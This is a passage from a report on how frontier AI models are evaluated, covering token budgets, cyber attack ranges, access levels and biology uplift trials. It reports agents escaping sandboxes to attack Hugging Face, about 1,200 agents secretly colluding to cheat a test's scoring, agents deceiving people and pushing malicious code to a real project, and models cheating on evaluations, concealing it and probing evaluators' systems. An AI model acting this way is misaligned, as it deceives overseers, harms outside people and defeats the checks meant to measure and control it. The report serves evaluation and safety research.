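| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro scores have levelled off. TerminalBench also seems to have little left to gain, but its scores are still climbing fairly steeply, with a gain of 1.3 points from about a third more tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

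On HealthBench, the clear exception, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget about 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent attacking a server can run its exploit and see whether it gets in, but a model giving medical advice has nothing to test the advice against.

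On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget added 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't. This matters for risk assessment because attackers get feedback in some fields and not in others. A hacker often finds out within seconds whether an attack worked, while somebody following a laboratory protocol may wait days for an ambiguous result. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a larger budget will improve results as steeply in biology as it does in cybersecurity.

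### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens can spend them on one attempt or divide them among several. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. But $p$ falls as each attempt gets shorter. Suppose a task can't be finished in under 8 million tokens. Ten attempts of 5 million will all fail. Five attempts of 10 million, each with a 30% chance, will produce at least one success 83% of the time. A single attempt of 50 million might succeed 60% of the time, so five attempts would be the best of these three options in this invented example.

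McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget. At the largest budgets, ten short attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. At smaller budgets, the long attempt was better on FrontierMath and both software benchmarks. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts.

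Even on HealthBench, where longer attempts hadn't helped, allowing ten attempts raised the score from 50% to 78%. But that score counts only the best attempt, and a person asking for medical advice wouldn't know which of the ten answers was best. The 78% shows that the models could produce good answers, though it is a poor guide to what a user would get.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, took the comparison up to 100 million tokens. They gave four agents open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space or speeding up a program, where there is always a better solution to look for. They rated solutions on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Independent attempts have a predictable rating on this scale. If one side makes $n$ attempts and the other $m$, every attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all,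 so the odds are $n$ to $m$ and the lead is

$$400\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}.$$

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points on any task. An agent that gains more than this from ten times the tokens is benefiting from its earlier work, while one that gains less would do better to start new attempts.

When Liu and colleagues pooled the tasks, several agents beat the 400-point rate at first, but all eventually fell below it. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points (odds of about 4.6 to 1) and ten short sessions by 355 points (about 7.7 to 1). So a tester who gives an agent one very long attempt can also underestimate it, and should try a few long attempts as well. The strongest human contestants kept improving for days on similar problems and eventually overtook the agents.

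### Time horizons

Many forecasts of AI progress use a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, which may be very different from the time the model takes. AISI uses an 80% horizon, which it finds by fitting a curve of success rate against human time and taking the point where the curve crosses 80%.

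For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the preceding year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because the extra tokens lengthened newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'.

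The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The trend is based only on frontier models from a single year, so a few releases could change it a lot. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The difference between the two budgets is better established than either growth rate.

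### Tokens and human hours

The horizon depends on the budget because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. The relationship is roughly a power law:

$$\text{tokens}=k\times\text{hours}^{a},$$

where the hours are those a skilled person would need and $a$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a one-hour task takes 3 million tokens (an assumption for illustration), then $k$ is 3 million. A 20-hour task would take $3\times20^{0.7}\approx24$ million tokens at the low end and $3\times20=60$ million at the high end. For comparison, no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million.

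Turning the formula round gives the longest task that a budget can cover:

$$\text{hours}=\left(\frac{\text{tokens}}{k}\right)^{1/a}.$$

With the same $k$, a budget of 2.5 million tokens runs out on tasks longer than about 50 minutes. A tester using that budget would see the model fail longer tasks and could easily conclude that they were too difficult. With 50 million tokens, the limit rises to at least 17 hours. By the formula, a budget 20 times larger should cover tasks at least 20 times longer, but the measured horizon grew only sevenfold, so running out of tokens can't be the only reason models fail long tasks.

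AISI also gives a rougher rule that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions. This rises faster than the fitted exponents, which imply that if an hour's work takes 3 million tokens, a 40-hour week takes 40 to 120 million. The rule is probably best read as a loose guide to scale. The fit may also underestimate how fast token use rises with task length, because it includes only tasks that some agent solved, and AISI's cyber runs stopped at 50 million tokens, so tasks that need more are missing.

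### Agents that improve themselves on a fixed budget

An attacker can also spend computing power on improving the agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, measured how much this helps an attacker who has no human expert or stronger model to learn from. The attacker had 8 GPU-hours on H100 chips, equivalent to running one of these data-centre processors for eight hours, which cost less than $36.

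The researchers tried five methods. Three use computing during the attack: starting again after a failure, allowing more steps in each attempt, and having the model rewrite its own instructions after reading its last failed attempt. The other two use computing beforehand. One trains the model on its own successful runs, and the other has the model redesign its scaffold.

The agent used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and was tested on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. It solved 58% with one attempt at each. Within the budget, the best method, rewriting the agent's instructions, raised this to over 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. It also did better than trying again with the same instructions. Testers who only repeat a test ten times may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

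Some of the gain comes from comparing several attempts with one. If every puzzle had a 58% chance of being solved, a second independent attempt would raise the score to 82%. Real puzzles aren't equally hard, and an agent may fail the same few every time, so retrying helps less than this. But attackers can also retry, at least against some targets.

Wei and colleagues separate targets by whether the attacker can start over. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can restart as often as they like. A live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, so the researchers assume the attacker gets a single attempt there. The attacker can still prepare beforehand, but preparation uses a lot of computing and improved results less when the computing budget was small. Allowing more steps in a single attempt didn't always help, because the agent sometimes repeated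 the same command until it ran out of steps.

The model trained on only 33 successful past runs, and five passes through them improved its results on new puzzles. But after ten passes, its attempts had become too similar, so retrying helped less.

By current standards, the model is weak and the puzzles are easy, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's best systems. The study's more lasting contribution is its advice that testers should keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

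### Choosing a budget for a given attacker

Irregular suggests looking at the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With invented figures:

| Limit per attempt | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | $1 | 2% | $50 |
| 20 million tokens | $4 | 16% | $25 |
| 50 million tokens | $8 | 20% | $40 |

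If the token limit is very low, almost every attempt fails, and if it is very high, the attacker pays for attempts that went wrong long ago. To measure capability without overspending, AISI recommends finding the limit where the cost per success is lowest, here 20 million tokens. That is a good model of a criminal with thousands of interchangeable targets, but somebody who wants to break into one particular company might gladly pay $40, or $4,000. A limit of 20 million is too low for that attacker, since any task that takes 30 million tokens would look impossible.

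The computing budget should therefore depend on what the attacker can afford, and large runs are already cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's December 2026 test on a well-defended imitation of a company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429. The models' safeguards were switched off, and an attacker using the public versions would first have to get past them. But at $168 a run, a group with $10,000 could pay for about 59 runs.

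A limit fixed in tokens also goes out of date when prices fall. At the price of that GPT-6.2 Astra run, about $2.30 per million tokens, $500 buys around 217 million. If the price halved twice before the next assessment, the same $500 would buy about 870 million. It makes more sense to decide how much money and time the attacker has, convert that into tokens, and allow for falling token prices over the period the assessment must cover.

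An attacker might also use a weaker model and let it run for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs roughly 25 times as much computing power at run time to perform equally well. It needs even more on long, hard tasks, where larger models gain more from each token. Attackers can therefore make up for some of a model's weakness by spending more on computing, but this could quickly become expensive for serious attacks.

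Testers also have to work within a budget. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, five attempts at each of its 71 narrow cyber tasks would cost around $3,550, which is modest for a government institute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some newer evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens. It introduces a program that stops repeating a test once the estimated success rate is precise enough, which saved 57–97% of the planned runs in trials. The program requires more data when the success rate seems to be below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find.

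Predicting the result of a large-budget run from a small-budget one would save even more computing, but so far this works badly. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models predicted the rest of an agent's run on a research task from the first 5–20%. Their predictions were no better than assuming the score would stay the same. With several runs of each task, the models could partly rank the tasks by how much improvement was left, which at least helps a tester decide where to use more computing.

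### Keeping a cap so that models can be compared

There are still good reasons to give every model the same computing budget. Like a shared harness, a shared budget keeps differences in the set-up out of the comparison. Without it, a developer could change the budget to make a new model look like a bigger advance, or a dangerous one look safer. A low score at a small budget is also useful, because it shows what somebody with little money could do.

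Comparing models at a single token limit can hide differences between them. Two models may score the same at 2.5 million tokens and very differently at 50 million. The agent that uses more tokens isn't always the better one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on a defensive security benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens the DeepSeek agents used.

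McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. This doesn't require a separate run for each budget, because testers can check what the agent had achieved at any earlier point in one long run. *Beyond Success Rate* studied lower budgets this way. The method works less well if the agent can see how many tokens it has left, as it can in *Agent in a Bottle*, since it might have worked differently with fewer. A run also can't show how the agent would have done with a larger budget than it was given. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly seemed to benefit from a larger budget, but its run had such a low limit that there was almost nothing to compare.

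Testers can therefore use a common cap for comparisons and a much larger budget for judging risk, provided that they publish both, but many publish neither. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the study's five main benchmarks, including developers' system cards and public leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit.

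## Access to networks and other systems

At the tools stage of the break-in example, the agent's shell runs on a disconnected machine, so there are no customer records to steal. At the system access stage, testers keep the tools the same and give the agent networks or other systems to use them on.

### Kinds of access

An agent with read permission on a database can copy its records, but it needs write permission to alter or delete them. Credentials, such as passwords and keys, let an agent act as a particular user, with all of that user's permissions. The network connection determines which other machines the agent can reach. An agent on a closed network can reach only the machines the testers put there, while one on the open internet can also reach machines that belong to other people.

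An agent's network access and its login credentials can vary independently. One agent might be connected to a whole company network but have no password, while another can log in to a payroll system but reach nothing else. Describing both only as having a shell would omit this difference. An internet connection also lets an agent do several things, such as download programs and send messages to strangers, and a tester may have meant to allow only downloads.

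Read access can also reveal more than testers expect. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sandbox on its research platform. The agent ran in OpenClaw, one of the harnesses from the ClawsBench experiments. Despite some countermeasures, it worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### From single challenges to cyber ranges

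A single hacking challenge gives an agent one target and usually one kind of problem. A *cyber range* instead simulates a network of computers and services with security weaknesses. The agent starts at one point and has to work through several machines to reach a goal. A password it finds on one machine may get it into the next, so its access grows during the run.

Small risks of failure add up over a long attack. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, an agent finishes a 5-step attack 77% of the time and a 32-step attack 19% of the time. Real agents can improve their chances by retrying a failed step, but they can also create new problems for themselves. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests built around whole attack scenarios, describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors.

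AISI's results also show this gap. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest single challenges on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. But the model failed some of its attempts at each of AISI's two cyber ranges, where it could use up to 100 million tokens.

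### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks, where the agent starts with a foothold inside. The agent must copy sensitive data out of a protected database, according to McFadyen and colleagues. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has a ReAct scaffold and standard security software. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical machinery.

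*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives results on both ranges for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. This required no particular skill from the person running the agent. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2–1.4 of the seven steps and never completed more than three.

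A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, which fits the average of 16 that AISI later reported for it. If the model kept gaining about six steps with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps. Newer models have completed the whole attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

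The step count overstates how much of the work an agent has done. The best run in the first set of results also reached 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated for the whole attack. On those figures, an expert would spend an average of about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes on each of the last 10. By April, AISI had raised its estimate for the whole attack by 43%, to 20 hours, so describing the range as a test of 20-hour attacks relies on an estimate that changed considerably between two publications.

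The averages also suggest that agents tend to get stuck at particular steps. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps over its ten attempts. Three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had been equally hard, a model with a 30% completion rate would average about 12 steps in its failed runs. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that AISI tested later, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a stall doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long task.

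How much an attacker gains by paying for more attempts depends on where the agent stalls. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help a lot if DeepSeek failed at random places, but hardly at all if every run stopped at the same step.

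An early obstacle can also hide what the model could do in later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test never properly measured its skill with industrial equipment. Testers could measure that skill by starting some runs at a later step, with the access that the earlier steps would have provided.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their 9 successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more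 likely. By July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones routinely, so the range was already becoming less useful for distinguishing the best models.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and did not plant an attack route in it. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

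Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

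The models' scores on single challenges gave little indication of such a large difference between them. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simple network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. From these scores alone, one would probably have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to solve Zero Energy at least occasionally.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This doesn't directly contradict AISI's result, because the targets were different and a setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. The error gave the agents access to internal systems from the start, though without login details, which AISI calls a position of "assumed compromise".

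If a model succeeds at a task, it should also succeed with more access, but a failure doesn't rule out success with more. The successes in this test therefore apply to attackers who start with at least as much access as the agents had, but they don't show that either model could break in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative, assuming that it started from the same position, because it failed with more access than AISI meant to provide. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. If everything else stays the same, the difference between the two scores will show how much the initial access helps.

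AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is reasonable in that better scaffolds, larger budgets and human guidance could improve the results. But the findings aren't a floor for an attacker outside the network, because the setup error helped the agents.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is more realistic because each computer has automated protection, but nobody watches the network or responds to intrusions. AISI also had to turn off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation.

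Some of the other omissions make the simulation harder to attack than a real network, because Zero Energy has no employees to fool and no forgotten old systems. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warns that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

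Defenders would matter partly because agents are slow and noisy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If a security team has a chance $d$ of catching the intruder in any given hour, the intruder stays undetected for $T$ hours with probability

$$P(\text{undetected})=(1-d)^T.$$

If $d$ were 5%, a figure chosen for illustration, a 15.4-hour intrusion would go unnoticed 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour one only 11% of the time. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates were the same on a range without defenders, but they might differ greatly on a defended one.

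Models don't seem to be improving at stealth as quickly as at breaking in. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges, found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences. They also missed hidden weak points, got very different results from run to run and struggled with long attacks after getting in.

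RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. It reports that one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target. So if testers don't fully reset a range between runs, a later agent may start with access that an earlier one obtained, and its success will look more impressive than it was.

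### When agents had more access than testers assumed

The setup error in Zero Energy did no harm outside the range because AISI had turned off internet access. In other tests in 2026, agents reached real systems.

Anthropic found four such incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

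These incidents are hard to interpret as evidence of what the model is willing to do, because the testers had told it that the targets weren't real. They show much more clearly that recording "closed network" next to those scores would have put them at the wrong level of access.

In the best-known incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board while trying to do well on the test. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned communication. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test,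 and they then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept it.

Each agent's sandbox was supposed to limit what that agent could reach, but the agents could reach one another. This undermines limits on computing as well as on access. If testers give each of 1,200 agents 10 million tokens and the agents share what they learn, the group has a budget of 12 billion tokens. One agent's success is then weak evidence of what a single agent could do with 10 million.

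AISI also had an incident later that month, although no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually does when measuring the most a model can do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the process. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

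Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used its accounts and files. Mythos 5's rate might have been lower if every run had started without them.

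Several parts of the set-up contributed to this behaviour. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the range without going beyond the intended task. But this only partly explains the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent knew it was acting on the real world.

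The July runs also show why the system access stage is hard to keep separate from external resources. AISI gave its agents no human helpers, but the agents could reach people over the internet and tried to recruit some by deception. They could therefore try to obtain other people's accounts and labour for themselves, which is what makes a capability reachable in Sharkey and colleagues' sense. A test with unrestricted internet access belongs partly to the external resources stage.

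Testers can avoid some of these mistakes by checking access from inside the environment. They can try to open the connections that are supposed to be closed before a run, and record every connection the agent makes during it. AISI reported in July that its engineers had used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own research platform. If testers discover afterwards that an agent had extra access, they should file the result under the access it really had. They may also need to repeat the test with the access they intended.

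Cutting the internet connection entirely is safer, but the evaluation may then understate what an attacker with internet access could do. AISI is responding by requiring a specific reason for granting internet access, adding finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and monitoring runs as they happen. Evaluators can also simulate the outside world. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time in simulations that put no real project at risk.

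### Cheating and the score

Agents with access to more systems also have more ways to cheat. AISI defines *cheating* as reaching a goal through an action outside the task or against its rules. In a hacking test, for example, an agent told to break into a target might instead attack the computer running the test or search the internet for the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked attempted to cheat in some of its runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

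AISI used a language model to find these attempts in the runs, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. Asking the models directly doesn't work well, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore also has people read the transcripts for results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

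One of AISI's worst cases came from a task that a setup error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. Testers usually check that a task is solvable so that failures are informative, but here this check would also have been a safety precaution.

METR (2026) shows how much cheating can affect a score. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

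| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The horizon is so sensitive because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if they count as successes. To turn a success rate into a horizon, suppose the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

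$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta=0.6$, chosen for illustration, the three success rates give horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours. Four disputed attempts out of ten are enough to change the answer about seventeenfold.

None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure can understate capability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Excluding cheating attempts assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes shows how often the model can get a passing score by any means, which may have little to do with the skill the test is meant to measure.

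METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, but based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also says that OpenAI had the right to review its post before publication, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Where there is time, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again. METR's elicitation guidelines recommend this for failures that have an easy fix, and it works equally well for successes that don't count. The original run is still worth keeping, especially in cybersecurity, because an agent that breaks into the scoring system instead of solving the task has still broken into a real computer system that its testers were trying to protect.

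## People, money and laboratories

An agent can carry out a whole network attack by itself, because it only has to act on computers. Most biological, chemical and nuclear harm requires somebody to obtain and work with materials. At the external resources stage, testers therefore usually test a person or group using a model. The result depends on the model and on what people ask it, whether they notice its mistakes and what they could already do without it.

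### Actors who start with different resources

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, uses ladders and gates to explain how a model's help combines with an actor's other resources. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff. Every actor starts with some of the rungs. A model can add more by writing code, planning or working out why an experiment failed, but the actor still can't reach the gate if other rungs are missing.

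A perfect explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to a novice, or even to an expert working alone, without uranium and centrifuges. A state with a civilian nuclear programme could use it because it already has scientists and industrial plant. In biology, CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This took expert staff, specially trained models and a lot of laboratory screening, so the same models would be far more useful to a well-equipped organisation than to a novice.

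For an actor with resources $R$, the uplift from model $m$ is

$$U(m,R)=P(\text{success}\mid R\text{ and }m)-P(\text{success}\mid R).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a project needs a sound plan and competent laboratory work, and that the model helps only with the plan.

| Actor | Chance of a sound plan | Chance of competent laboratory work | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without the model | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
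| Novice with the model | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Expert without the model | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Expert with the model | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The model multiplies the novice's chance of success by eight and the expert's by only 1.5, but the expert gains more in absolute terms, 15 percentage points compared with 1.4. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts tried, the model would add about 14 successes among the novices and 1.5 among the experts. Which group matters more therefore depends on how many of each would try, which tests of the model can't measure.

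### A randomised trial in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much models help novices who have to do the physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instruction in biology.

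An independent statistician assigned the participants to two groups at random. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in things nobody measured, such as patience or steady hands. If people had chosen their own group, the most motivated might all have picked the models.

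The *control group* had the internet but no models, so that the trial would measure what the models added beyond what people could learn from sources like YouTube. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the control group's devices, and blocked messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples didn't, because two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together.

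Before the trial started, the researchers registered completing all three core tasks as the *primary outcome*, the main result by which they would judge the trial. The tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Choosing one main outcome in advance matters because a trial with many outcomes will usually show some differences by chance. With four independent outcomes and the usual 5% limit on false positives, at least one would appear "significant" by chance alone about 19% of the time.

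Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with models doing anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about 2.6.

Models seem to have helped most with growing cells. In the group with models, 68.8% completed this task, compared with 55.3% in the control group, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in completion rates was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, of whom 79.7% completed the task with models and 62.5% without. However, excluding the others could bias the comparison despite random assignment, since having a model could affect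 who keeps coming. This bias is probably small, because 64 people remained in each group.

### Odds and success rates

The UK AI Security Institute found a much larger effect when non-experts only had to write a protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

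The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If $p_1$ is the success rate with the model and $p_0$ the rate without it, the *odds ratio* is

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

An odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The increase depends on how many would have succeeded anyway:

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of the success rates |
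|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the claim. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain but roughly three and a half times as high. From a baseline of 5%, the confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 would correspond to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with models, so even the lower end is well above the baseline.

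### Novices compared with the models they used

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. The 47 participants with scientific and programming backgrounds did the long coding tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. The other 10, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the shorter questions and alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next. Alternation lets the researchers compare each person's results with and without models, but it is weaker than random assignment because people can predict which condition comes next.

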